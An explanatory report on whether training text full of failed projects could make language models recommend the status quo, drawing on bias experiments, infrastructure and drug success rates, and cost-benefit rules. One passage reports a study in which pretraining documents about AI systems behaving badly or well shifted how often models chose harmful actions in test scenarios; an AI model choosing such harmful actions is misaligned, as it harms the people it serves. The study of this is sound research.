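# Status quo bias in AI advice and the record of failed projects

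## Status quo bias, base rates and how language models learn to advise

Status quo bias is the tendency to favour an option because it is already in place, beyond what its merits and the cost of switching justify. Economists and psychologists have studied it in people since the 1980s. People now ask AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for advice on many of the same decisions. These models learned from text that contains a great deal about cancelled projects, cost overruns and public opposition. This material, called the failure record in this report, might make them recommend existing or familiar options more often than the facts justify.

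In September 2026, Edinburgh councillors voted to put a £1.7 billion tram extension to a hospital in the south of the city ahead of a northern route, as Fleming (2026) reported in *Plans for £1.7bn Edinburgh tram extension to hospital approved by council*. In *Lib Dems slam lack of answers in new tram report*, the Edinburgh Liberal Democrats attribute that order to widespread public opposition to the northern proposals and complain that nobody has shown where the money will come from. Suppose a councillor asks a language model whether the city should build a new rail line or keep its buses, and the model recommends the buses. Its training text very likely covers many rail schemes that went wrong, and Edinburgh's own first tram led to a public inquiry.

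That may be good advice. For the failure record to have biased it, three things must hold:

- The record is skewed, so that failures take up more of the text than they did of the world.
- The model absorbs the skew and ends up with too gloomy a picture of rail.
- The gloomy picture shifts the advice.

Any of these three links can fail without the others. A model might judge rail accurately and lean towards buses for some unrelated reason, or judge rail pessimistically and recommend the tram anyway. No published study seems to have tested all three links together, and a result about one link is weak evidence about the others.

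### The 1988 experiments

The standard measurement of status quo bias comes from research on people. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. In the neutral version of one question, the student has inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and must choose among shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds, each with stated returns. In the status quo version, the student inherits a portfolio with a significant part already invested in one of the four, is told that taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant, and decides whether to leave the portfolio alone. Each student saw only one version.

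| Option | Chosen when already in place | Chosen in the neutral version | Chosen when another option was in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

These are small groups (the 47% is 9 students out of 19), so the pooled result matters more. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two lines to the answers from all their two-, three- and four-way choices. If N is the share of people who pick an option in the neutral version, then:

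- share when the option is in place = 0.17 + 0.83 × N
- share when another option is in place = 0.83 × N

The gap between the two lines is 17 percentage points for every value of N. A two-way choice that splits evenly in the neutral version splits roughly 59 to 41 in favour of whichever option is the status quo. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. Under this formula, an option chosen by 10% of people in the neutral version gets about 25% as the status quo, while one chosen by 90% rises only to about 92%.

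The students answered hypothetical questions for no money, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in real choices. At Harvard, 9.8% of employees who enrolled in 1986 picked the long-standing Blue Cross plan, compared with 31% of those who had enrolled earlier. Some of that gap could reflect sensible choices, since changing plans may mean changing doctors.

The experiments have held up fairly well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) reran four of the questions on two online samples of just over 300 Americans each. They found good support for the effect in the questions about the inheritance, college jobs and splitting a road safety budget, but little in the one about the colour of a new car.

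The budget question, which produced the strongest effect, gives almost no information about the merits of each split. Samuelson and Zeckhauser conceded that a respondent could plausibly assume somebody had picked the current split for a good reason. A respondent can't infer anything similar from a car's current colour, and could change it just by telling the dealer. So part of the 17 points may reflect reasonable inference, which the questionnaire didn't rule out.

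The same design works on language models. A frame swap gives a model the same choice twice and changes only which option is in place, or which one follows from doing nothing. A model shows status quo bias if it recommends buses for a city that runs buses and trams for an otherwise identical city that runs trams, when switching costs are stated and negligible. If it recommends buses both times, it has a low estimate of trams, which may or may not be accurate. The record of failed projects could plausibly produce either pattern. Stories of failed tram lines might lower a model's estimate of trams in particular, or they might bias it against change in general, because most of them describe an attempt to change something. Only the bias against change would make the model's recommendations differ between the two cities.

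### Inaction, familiarity and good reasons to stay put

Keeping the buses also means doing nothing, which brings in a separate bias called omission bias. This is the tendency to favour inaction over action when the outcomes are equivalent, or to favour whichever outcome inaction brings. The classic example is vaccination. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, describe an earlier experiment in which people imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000 would be an improvement, yet most people wanted a rate well below 9, and the reluctant ones would on average accept only about 5.

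To separate the two biases, an experimenter needs a scenario in which change happens unless someone acts to prevent it. For example, Edinburgh's bus contracts might lapse next year unless the council renews them, with a tram automatically replacing the buses. Status quo bias would then favour the buses, while omission bias would favour the tram. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, used scenarios with this structure and found that people preferred to do nothing even when that brought change. They concluded that omission bias accounts for at least part of what looks like status quo bias. In their 1994 experiments, they found some attachment to the status quo that omission bias could not explain, so both biases seem to be real.

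The size of omission bias in decisions is less certain. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77 and some sign of publication bias. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgments of blame. Work on language models does not always distinguish the two biases. *CogBias* (2026), for example, treats them under one heading, though it cites the experiments that separated them.

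Familiarity is easier to mistake for status quo bias in a language model than in a person, because a model has seen some names vastly more often than others. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three commercial models to recommend one of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones, with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. The real brand won all 670 trials. But in head-to-head choices, an invented brand needed a rating only about 0.075 stars higher to win half the time, although Claude Sonnet's preference for the real brand was much harder to overcome than the other two models'. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, found a more persistent preference. They had eight models, now old, start software projects for which the popular language Python is a poor fit. The models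 used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a less common language that suits such work better.

Both studies show that a model can favour well-known options even when no record of failure is involved. They don't test status quo bias, because the imagined shopper owned no moisturiser and the software projects had no existing code. For trams, familiarity and the record of failure may have opposite effects, because a widely reported failure also makes the technology more familiar.

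There are also good reasons to keep what one has. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that switching costs money, the alternative is uncertain, and a fresh analysis may not be worth the effort. If a tram would bring Edinburgh £20 million a year more in benefits than its buses but cost £30 million a year more to build and run, recommending the buses follows from those figures. A poor track record for trams belongs in the same calculation because it affects how much more the tram is likely to cost.

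### Base rates, reference classes and calibration

To include a track record in that sum, an adviser needs a base rate, which is the share of comparable past cases that had a given outcome. If 20 of 50 past urban rail lines ran far over budget, the base rate of a large overrun is 40%.

The 50 lines are the reference class, the past cases used to calculate the base rate, and choosing a different class can change the result a lot. Suppose 12 of the 50 were extensions of a working network and only 3 of those ran far over. The base rate for extensions would then be 25%, and the Edinburgh scheme would look considerably safer. But that rate would be less reliable because it comes from only 12 cases, and one more overrun among them would have raised it to 33%.

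Planners first used this method in practice in Edinburgh, where the consultants Ove Arup reviewed the business case for a proposed second tram line in 2004. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the reference class as 46 rail projects that the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had chosen for their similar regulation and contracts. Arup concluded that the promoters' allowance for optimism might be too low, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013).

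*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) sets out the full procedure in three steps: picking comparable past projects, finding their overruns, and asking whether the project at hand is riskier or safer than they were. An adviser who skips the last step ignores differences in risk between tram projects. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) argues that past outcomes help most with things a place has never tried, such as a first urban rail system. Edinburgh was in that position in 2004 but no longer is, so a model that relies on accounts of first lines would be using the wrong class for the 2026 extension.

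Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 rail schemes a 40% chance of a large overrun, and about 40 have one, the model is well calibrated on that set. If only 20 do, its forecasts are too pessimistic, and advice that relies on them will be biased towards keeping whatever the city already has. Even a model that forecasts overruns perfectly could favour the status quo, by giving a possible loss from building more weight than an equal loss from not building.

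### From text about the past to a recommendation

A language model's picture of rail comes from what people write about it, not from a count of rail lines. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text, a word or piece of a word at a time. People write about what is newsworthy, so how often something appears in text can differ from how often it happens. Linguists call this gap reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives an example: writers mention a person dying more often than a person breathing, although breathing is far more common.

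The same thing could happen with trams. Suppose 30 of 100 lines fail, and each failure generates 50 articles while each success generates 10. Failures then account for 1,500 of 2,200 articles, or 68%, although the true base rate is 30%. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that a model's probabilities for strings of words reflect how people express things, and match the probabilities of events only to the extent that writing reflects how often those events happen. A model won't necessarily estimate 68%, because its training text also includes published overrun statistics, which it may have learned, and promoters' optimistic forecasts, which would lower its estimate.

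*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a modest amount of text can change what a model recommends, though on a different subject, the behaviour of AI systems. The researchers trained models from scratch and varied how the training text described AI behaviour. When documents about AI systems behaving well made up roughly 1% of the text, the rate at which a model chose the harmful action in test scenarios fell from 45% to 9%. Documents about AI systems behaving badly raised it only to 51%, and had no effect on questions they did not cover.

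Those bad-behaviour documents are the closer match to stories of failed projects, so the small effect should lower expectations somewhat. The comparison is loose in any case, because stories about trams, unlike stories about AI, don't describe how something like the model behaves.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, ratings that compare answers, and rewards. It might correct a skew from pretraining, leave it alone or add to it. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the benefit of the good-behaviour documents lasted through this stage. The model with extra bad-behaviour text did better after post-training than the one without it, although some other training schedules left lasting harm.

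Post-training can also amplify an imbalance in the training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from two groups of people, mixed in known proportions. On questions covered in training, the models gave the majority group's answer more often than its share of the examples would imply. This excess mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. If the people who write and rate example answers slightly favor caution about big projects, the same process could make a model's advice more cautious still, though the study tested survey opinions rather than decisions about whether to build something.

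A familiarity effect may appear at this stage too. Developers often steer post-training with reward models, which are programs that score candidate answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), all ten reward models tested gave more common words higher scores on prompts about the "best" thing, and seven did so on prompts about the "worst". Much of the "best" result arises because pleasant words are common. After an adjustment for sentiment, the effect held in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst". This is weak evidence about advice, because scoring single words is very different from making a recommendation on trams.

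A model with web search can also find reports of failed projects while answering a question. Chu and Hou point out that a recommendation may draw on what a model learned in training, what it retrieves, or both. The answer the councillor receives would then depend partly on which articles about Edinburgh's trams the search returned, and newspapers wrote those articles under the same incentives as the ones in the training text.

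## What the record of failed and opposed projects contains

To tell whether writing about projects is skewed, one needs a count of how the projects turned out. For construction and technology, probably the best count comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, the planning researcher whose rail data Edinburgh's consultants used in 2004, and two co-authors. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare the costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. They divide each project's actual cost by its budget at the final investment decision, the point at which the owner commits to building, and remove inflation. These are ten of the 23 types:

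| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

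Across all 23 types, just under half of the projects came in on or under budget, and about 18% went more than 50% over. The belief that big projects nearly always go badly wrong is therefore too pessimistic for most types, though not for the Olympics.

Some of these rows are based on very few cases, such as the 2% for solar, which is one project out of 41. The projects in the sample also probably did better than projects in general, because organisations that keep good records and share them tend to be better managed. A project abandoned half-built has no final cost, so it can't appear in this table.

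The table also covers only cost, so it doesn't show whether a rail line that ran 39% over budget was still worth building, or whether one that came in on budget carries many passengers. It has no row for the alternative of keeping the buses.

### Why solar farms stay close to budget

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute much of the spread to modularity. A module is a unit whose parts depend heavily on each other and only weakly on anything outside, so a problem in one module tends to stay there. A solar farm is the clearest case, because it repeats one part, the solar cell, to make panels, then rows of panels, then a farm. Crews do the same job thousands of times and get better at it. The cells also get cheaper, by about 20% each time production doubles.

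Most nuclear plants are closer to one-offs, because builders adapt much of the design to the site and meet many problems for the first time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that the cost of nuclear power has generally risen with experience.

In a comparison of 11,011 projects, the 612 of four highly modular types (solar, wind, electricity transmission and pipelines) ran 12% over budget on average, while the other 10,399 ran 54% over. Overruns of more than 50% occurred in 8% of the modular projects and 19% of the rest.

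The two groups differ most among their worst projects. The researchers fitted a Pareto distribution to the overruns, in which the share of projects whose actual cost exceeds x times the budget falls in proportion to x^(−α):

- For modular projects, α is 2.63. Of the projects in the tail that pass a given multiple of their budget, about one in six also pass twice that multiple, since 2^(−2.63) ≈ 0.16.
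- For the others, α is 0.97, and about half of them do.

When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. The average of past cases then keeps jumping as new disasters are added, so it is a poor guide to the next project. The 54% is therefore much less reliable than the 12%.

The test is weaker than it looks because the researchers seem to have picked the four modular types after looking at the ranking. Those four have the lowest average overruns of all 23 types, so some gap between the two groups' averages was guaranteed. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects, and IT projects make up more than half of the second group. Leaving out IT would cut the second group's average overrun from 54% to about 33%, although its share of very large overruns would barely change.

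The explanation still seems plausible, but it doesn't match the divide between old and new technology. Dams are an old technology with large overruns, while solar and wind farms stayed closer to budget than fossil-fuel plants did. On this evidence, accurate information about construction costs would give a model no reason to favour a new gas plant over a wind farm, though it would give some reason to expect a bigger overrun from a tram than from a road.

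### How often new drugs succeed

In medicine, the nearest equivalent is the share of drugs entering human trials that regulators eventually approve. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), a white paper from a company that sells drug industry data, puts it at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023. An article of the same title from Citeline's parent company, Norstella, gives the rate for each stage. About 47% of drugs get through Phase I, which mainly checks safety, and 28% of those get through Phase II, which looks for early signs that the drug works. Of those, 55% get through the large trials of Phase III, and regulators approve 92% of the drugs that pass. Multiplying the four rates gives the overall 6.7%.

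The success rate depends heavily on what one counts. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 14.3% for 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, with AbbVie at 8% and Amgen at 23%. Part of the difference from Citeline's figure comes from the paper's method, which counts each active ingredient once and treats its first approval as a success. If a company tests one drug against five diseases and wins approval for one of them, this method counts one success in one attempt, whereas counting each disease separately gives one in five.

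The field of medicine matters as well. Citeline reports 19.1% for blood disorders but only 4.7% for cancer.

These rates have not improved much since the 1960s. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) collected 25 publications on the subject and found average failure rates of about 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. Several of them work for groups that promote alternatives to animal testing and so have an interest in showing that current methods fail, but their recent figures agree with the industry's own.

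Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, says that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were the same as in 2024. The "signal" in the title concerns drugs that small companies developed with the help of AI. Of these drugs, 75% got through Phase I, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. They did no better than those drugs in Phase II, however, and there are few of them.

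None of these figures describes drugs that doctors can already prescribe, because those drugs have been approved. A model that applied the 90% failure rate to a newly approved treatment would be using the wrong reference class.

### Where the text departs from the counts

Flyvbjerg and colleagues left newspaper reports out of their data because they considered them unreliable. Language models learn from many such reports, which can make a bad record look worse. For example, *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg) found that all 23 Games since 1960 with usable data went over budget, by an average of 159% after adjusting for inflation. According to the study, the media usually report the nominal overrun, which includes inflation and averages 302%.

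The two measures differ most for the 1984 Winter Games in Sarajevo, which went over budget by 1,257% in nominal terms and 118% in real terms. A model that learned from the headlines would correctly predict that the Games always go over budget, but would overestimate the typical overrun by a factor of about two.

The amount of coverage could distort the picture further. The earlier tram example used an invented ratio, in which each failure generates five times as many articles as each success. If that ratio applied to real projects, and a failure means going more than 50% over budget, the 27% of rail projects that fail would account for 65% of the articles about rail projects. For solar farms, the share would rise from 2% to 11%. The gap between the two technologies would grow from 25 percentage points to 54, even though reporters favored bad news equally in both cases.

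Cancelled plans add a lot of text to the record, including forecasts and objections that nobody can check because the plans were never carried out. Hamburg dropped its bid for the 2024 Olympics after a referendum, Rome withdrew because of the debt, and Budapest pulled out after local opposition. The Australian state of Victoria cancelled the 2026 Commonwealth Games when the reported cost rose from A$2.6 billion to between A$6 billion and A$7 billion. The cities may well have been right to withdraw, given that the Paris Games went 115% over budget in real terms, but a mistaken withdrawal would have left much the same kind of text.

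Existing systems also do harm, mostly in small amounts that nobody announces. A city's buses run late and its traffic pollutes the air every week for decades. A tram project concentrates its disruption in a few years of roadworks, and it has a published budget that a reporter can compare with the spending, while the existing road has no such budget. This seems likely to make the existing system look better in text than it is, though overrun data can't show by how much.

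Other text errs in the opposite direction. Promoters publish low estimates, and on Budzier and Flyvbjerg's figures the average Olympic bid budget covers only 38% of the final cost. Official accounts can leave things out as well. The organisers of the Tokyo Games reported a cost of $13.7 billion, while estimates that add the excluded items run from $19.2 billion to $33.4 billion. (The top figure includes transport links and a weather satellite, so it is probably too high.)

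In medicine, the larger distortion may be survivorship bias, which arises when failed cases drop out of view. A successful drug leads to prescribing guides, comparisons with rival drugs and years of discussion among patients, while a drug that fails early may leave little more than an entry in a trial registry. Schuhmacher and colleagues noticed that companies keep their Phase I entries to a minimum to avoid helping competitors, and the publications that Filipova and colleagues collected don't name the drugs that failed. A model's training data may include many statements that nine in ten drugs fail but almost no text about any particular drug that failed. If so, the record could make the model too optimistic about an experimental drug while still making it too pessimistic about a tram.

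These studies leave open which of these pressures is stronger overall, because none of them counted articles. To find out, someone could take a list of projects with known outcomes, such as Flyvbjerg's, and measure how much text each project generated. Each field would need its own measurement, since a result for rail would be weak evidence about drugs.

### What public opposition measures

Unlike a cost overrun, an objection is a judgement, and people usually make it before they have seen the result. It can be good evidence about whether a scheme will get built, as the fate of Edinburgh's northern tram route may illustrate, but it is weaker evidence about whether residents would like the scheme once it was there.

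In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy*, Andersson, Timmons and colleagues (2025) at the Economic and Social Research Institute in Dublin measured how differently people judge a street layout when it already exists and when it is only planned. In their first experiment, 800 adults read about a layout for a town's main street, with one lane for cars, a cycle lane on each side, wide pavements and bike parking. Half of them read that the town already had this layout, and half that there was a plan to introduce it. Everyone then rated the layout from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like).

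The existing layout scored 5.47 on average and the planned one 4.68. Fewer than 10% of people rated the existing layout negatively, compared with almost 25% for the plan. Three further experiments found the same effect. Across the three experiments that recorded travel habits, the pooled gap was 0.49 standard deviations, larger than the difference between drivers and non-drivers or between cyclists and non-cyclists.

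The researchers think that people judging a plan start by looking for what could go wrong. When participants in the third experiment listed their thoughts about the layout, 44% of those judging the plan put negative thoughts ahead of positive ones, compared with 21% of those judging the existing layout. In the first experiment, people chose which questions they wanted answered. Those judging the plan were more likely to ask about the effects on local businesses (70% against 55%) and less likely to ask about community health (19% against 29%). A local newspaper that answered such readers' questions would publish more about a plan's risks than its benefits.

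The two descriptions differ in more than their timing, so the experiment isn't a perfect frame swap. Only the planned version mentions losing parking spaces outside the shops. It also implies a period of construction, which is a real drawback of switching. Some people may have rated the plan lower for these reasons, even though the question asked about the layout and not the decision to build it. Readers could also fairly infer, as with the 1988 budget question, that the town had kept an existing layout for a good reason.

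Real schemes seem to follow a similar pattern. Andersson and colleagues cite earlier research showing that controversial policies such as congestion charges (fees for driving into a busy area) often become more popular after a city introduces them. The Irish National Transport Authority's *Recommendations for Active Travel Communication* also says that walking and cycling schemes tend to become more popular once they are in place.

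Support may rise because people discover benefits they hadn't expected, or simply because they get used to the change. The polls also suffer from survivorship bias, because governments are more likely to drop or reverse schemes that stay unpopular, and those schemes then contribute fewer later polls. So the pattern of rising support doesn't show that the original objections were mistaken.

ESRI's *Active travel schemes have more positive effects than people expect* summarises a review of international research on walking and cycling schemes. The measured effects on local food shops and other retailers tend to be positive or neutral, and the schemes can reduce congestion, whereas opponents usually expect harm to businesses and traffic. The National Transport Authority and an Irish county council commissioned the review, and both have an interest in such schemes. The Authority accepts that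 communities sometimes have legitimate reasons to object.

If these findings hold more widely, the timing of opposition would skew the record even if every article were accurate. Councils consult residents before they build, which is when people are most critical, and rarely ask them again ten years later. The record would then contain many judgements of planned cycle lanes and few of finished ones. This would affect a model's advice if the model treated early objections as a measure of how people feel about the finished scheme. The ESRI experiments tested only people, so they can't show whether models do this.

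### Forecasting a project that has no predecessors

An adviser who distrusts the text can use the counts instead. The standard method is reference class forecasting, whose three steps appeared earlier in connection with Edinburgh's trams. It produces an uplift, a percentage that planners add to an estimate to reach a chosen probability of staying within budget.

Edinburgh's new extension is estimated to cost £1.7 billion. In Flyvbjerg's data, 27% of rail projects went more than 50% over budget. If the extension is a typical rail project, a budget of £2.55 billion, 50% above the estimate, would have a 73% chance of being enough. A council that wanted an 80% chance would have to add more. This is only a rough guide, and it may be optimistic because the table measures overruns from the final investment decision. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say overruns would be significantly larger if measured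 from an early business case.

The method needs a set of comparable past projects, and a new technology may not have one. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* that fusion power plants, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, have no past fleet to use as a reference class. STEP, the British programme to build a prototype fusion plant, therefore draws its comparisons from conventional nuclear plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport projects.

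Flyvbjerg's table illustrates how much the choice of reference class matters. Suppose engineers estimate that a fusion plant will cost £10 billion. Adding the average overrun for nuclear power raises that to £22 billion, while the aerospace average of 60% gives £16 billion and the rail average gives about £14 billion. A mixed class would fall in between, depending on how many projects of each kind it included. Woodruff and colleagues call borrowing from other fields the only practical option for now, but acknowledge that the risks in one field may not carry over to another.

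Fusion has a record of experiments, some of it discouraging. The United States cancelled the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, a device for confining hot fusion fuel with magnets, after its costs rose far above early estimates that outside reviewers had checked. Later analyses found that the planners had badly underestimated how hard the new components would be to manufacture and how much rework and quality control they would need.

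That is relevant to a first power plant, which would also need many new components. It is much less relevant to a tenth plant, whose builders could learn from the first nine. Adding more cases is difficult because, as Woodruff and colleagues report, early cost estimates and detailed risk registers often remain confidential.

A language model asked about fusion also lacks cost data from a finished fleet of plants, though its training text may include company forecasts, accounts of experiments and stories of cancellation. If it predicts that a plant will cost three times its budget, nobody can check its calibration against past fusion plants. Critics can only argue that it based its estimate on the wrong class of projects, and there are no outcome data yet to show which class is right.

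## When a poor track record justifies caution and when it becomes bias

Even with an accurate forecast, an adviser needs a rule for whether to build that combines the chance of success with what the city could gain, what it could lose and what it already has. A tram with a 50% chance of failing might be worth building if success would bring large benefits, while one with a 20% chance of failing might not be if the buses already work well.

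A simple version is to recommend the new option if

pB − (1 − p)L − S > V

where:

- p is the chance that the new option succeeds
- B is the benefit if it succeeds
- L is the loss if it fails
- S is the cost of switching, which the city pays either way
- V is the value of the incumbent option, here the buses

The left-hand side is the expected value of the new option, meaning its average over many similar cases. If B = 100, L = 40, S = 5 and V = 20, all in millions of pounds, the left-hand side simplifies to 140p − 45, which exceeds 20 when p is above 0.464. The city should therefore build the tram if the true success rate is 0.5, which makes the tram worth 25, but keep its buses if the rate is 0.4, which makes it worth only 11.

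An adviser who recommends the buses in the second case isn't biased, even after doing the same for a hundred similar schemes in a row. We therefore can't learn much about a model's bias from how often it recommends the incumbent option unless we also know roughly what the right answers were.

A poor track record can also justify caution by raising L, the loss if the project fails. If a failed tram would cost 80 instead of 40, the threshold probability of success rises to 0.583, and a tram with even odds is no longer worth building. This matters most for one-off projects such as nuclear plants, whose worst overruns are so large that the average of past cases is a poor guide.

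The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the manual for appraising public spending, tells officials to calculate how much a key assumption would have to change before an option stopped being value for money. For the tram, p would have to fall to 0.464 or, if p is 0.5, L would have to rise to 50. These figures would help the councillor more than a recommendation alone, because someone who thinks the model's estimates for trams are too pessimistic could see whether correcting them would change the answer.

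### Counting mentions instead of projects

If each failure generates three times as much text as each success, 100 trams with a true success rate of 0.5 produce 50 articles about successes and 150 about failures. A reader who counts articles infers a success rate of 50 out of 200, or 0.25. At that rate the tram appears to be worth −10, so the reader wrongly rejects it.

More generally, if each failure generates k times as much text as each success, the reader infers

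q = p / (p + k(1 − p))

With k = 3, the inferred rate exceeds the threshold of 0.464 only when the true rate exceeds 0.722. This reader makes the right decision about trams with a success rate below 0.464 or above 0.722, but wrongly rejects those in between. The loss is largest near the top of that range. Rejecting a tram with a success rate of 0.5 loses 5, but rejecting one with a rate of 0.7 loses 33, because that tram would be worth 53 and the buses are worth 20.

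If most of the choices a model faces are easy, a skewed record could badly distort its probabilities and still leave most of its recommendations unchanged. Close decisions change much more easily. For the tram with even odds, the decision flips once a failure generates about 16% more text than a success.

The ratio of three is invented, but reporting bias is real. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), language models overcome this skew to some extent but still tend to reflect the biases in their training text.

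Larger models seem to be less misled by what people leave out of their writing. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked models for the typical colours of objects, which people rarely bother to write down. Earlier studies had found that small models such as GPT-2 exaggerate the skew this creates in text. The larger GPT-3 and PaLM did significantly better and came closer to human judgments.

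Today's models are far more capable than any of these, so they probably don't work by simply counting mentions. But the colour study tests only whether a model absorbs a skew, and it uses an easy subject. Far fewer people know what share of tram lines succeed than know what colour a banana is, so a model may have less text to correct a skew about tram lines.

### Errors that accurate counts don't prevent

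An adviser who has the right base rate can still misuse it by counting the same risk twice. The success rate of 0.5 already reflects every tram that failed. If the adviser also cuts the expected benefit by 20% because trams have a poor record, the tram's value falls from 25 to 15 and the buses look like the better choice.

A second discount can be hard to spot. In *Risk in cost–benefit analysis* (2005), Australia's Bureau of Transport and Regional Economics (BTRE) warned against adding a risk premium to the discount rate, the annual percentage by which appraisers mark down future benefits. On top of a 5% rate, a premium of 2 percentage points cuts the value of benefits by a further 2% in the first year and 17% in the tenth. British appraisers look 60 years ahead for a railway, and by then the further cut would be 68%. The premium barely changes construction costs, which come early, so it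 penalises projects for lasting a long time, whatever their risk. BTRE recommends putting probabilities on the possible outcomes instead, as the rule above does.

Two advisers can also each add an allowance for the same risk without knowing about the other's. If the £1.7 billion estimate for Edinburgh's tram extension already includes an allowance for optimism, a model that adds another 50% because rail projects overrun counts that risk twice. The UK government also expects appraisers to reduce the allowance as a project deals with specific risks. If a council has paid to survey the pipes under a street and move those in the way, it shouldn't keep the full allowance for pipe problems.

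Some extra caution is legitimate even when a forecast is unbiased, because outcomes still vary around it. BTRE distinguishes this variation from bias and argues that appraisers can usually ignore it when a project spreads its benefits over many people, but not when the project could greatly affect a few. By the same reasoning, a patient choosing a risky treatment has more reason than a city choosing a tram to accept a lower expected benefit in exchange for more certainty.

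Another way to misuse accurate data is to choose too broad a reference class. In the data that Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected, solar, wind, transmission, fossil-fuel, hydroelectric and nuclear projects together ran more than 50% over budget 31% of the time. Of the 249 projects with overruns that large, 219 were dams or nuclear plants.

The table below treats a large overrun as a failure and keeps the same invented amounts, including 20 for the incumbent option.

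| Project | Value using the pooled rate | Value using its own rate |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm | 52 | 92 |
| Nuclear plant | 52 | 19 |

The pooled rate makes the solar farm look much worse than it is. It also makes the nuclear plant look worth building, when the plant's own record puts it just below the incumbent option. A broad class can therefore produce too much or too little caution, depending on the project.

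Advisers can also forget that the incumbent option has risks. Say the buses are worth 20 if all goes well, but have a 20% chance of trouble, such as a collapse in passenger numbers, that would make them worth −20. Their expected value is then 12, and the success rate the tram needs to beat them falls from 0.464 to 0.407. A tram with a success rate of 0.45 is worth 18, so an adviser who treats the buses as a safe 20 would wrongly reject it.

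The UK government tells appraisers to describe the costs and risks of business as usual and not to set its value to zero. It also warns that overstating these costs makes action look too attractive. A language model seems more likely to understate them, because people probably write less about the slow harm that existing systems do than about failed projects.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

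The decision rule compares building now with keeping the buses, but a council can often wait. In *Quasi-option value*, the OECD explains that waiting has a value of its own only if the decision is uncertain and hard to undo, and the delay brings new information.

The OECD's example is a forest that could become farmland. The value of the crops is known, but the forest might contain valuable genetic information that nobody has found yet. People can preserve the forest now and still clear it later, but they can't undo the clearing. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the option of waiting if it compares only clearing the forest now with preserving it forever.

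The tram works the same way if the council can't recover its money after building. Suppose the council could delay building for a study that predicts whether the tram will succeed, and that the study and the delay together cost 10. With a success rate of 0.5, building now is worth 25 and keeping the buses permanently is worth 20.

| How often the study is right | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
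| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 15 | Build now |
| 60% | 19.5 | Build now |
| 80% | 33.5 | Wait |
| 100% | 47.5 | Wait |

In the 80% case, the study is encouraging half the time. The tram's chance of success then rises to 0.8, which makes it worth 67. The other half of the time, the chance falls to 0.2 and the council keeps its buses, worth 20. The average is 43.5, or 33.5 after subtracting the cost of 10.

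So it can be right to advise against building now even when the tram has a higher expected value than the buses. This advice can look just like bias, but it differs because the case for waiting depends on learning something. In this example, the study has to be right at least 68% of the time to justify the delay. A model that recommends further study should be able to say what the study would find out and how that could change the decision. If it recommends the same delay when nothing is left to learn, the value of waiting can't explain its advice.

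There isn't much evidence on how large this value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, where the option to wait justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. It mattered a great deal in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, where the compensation they wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they were willing to pay, on average, for the improvement.

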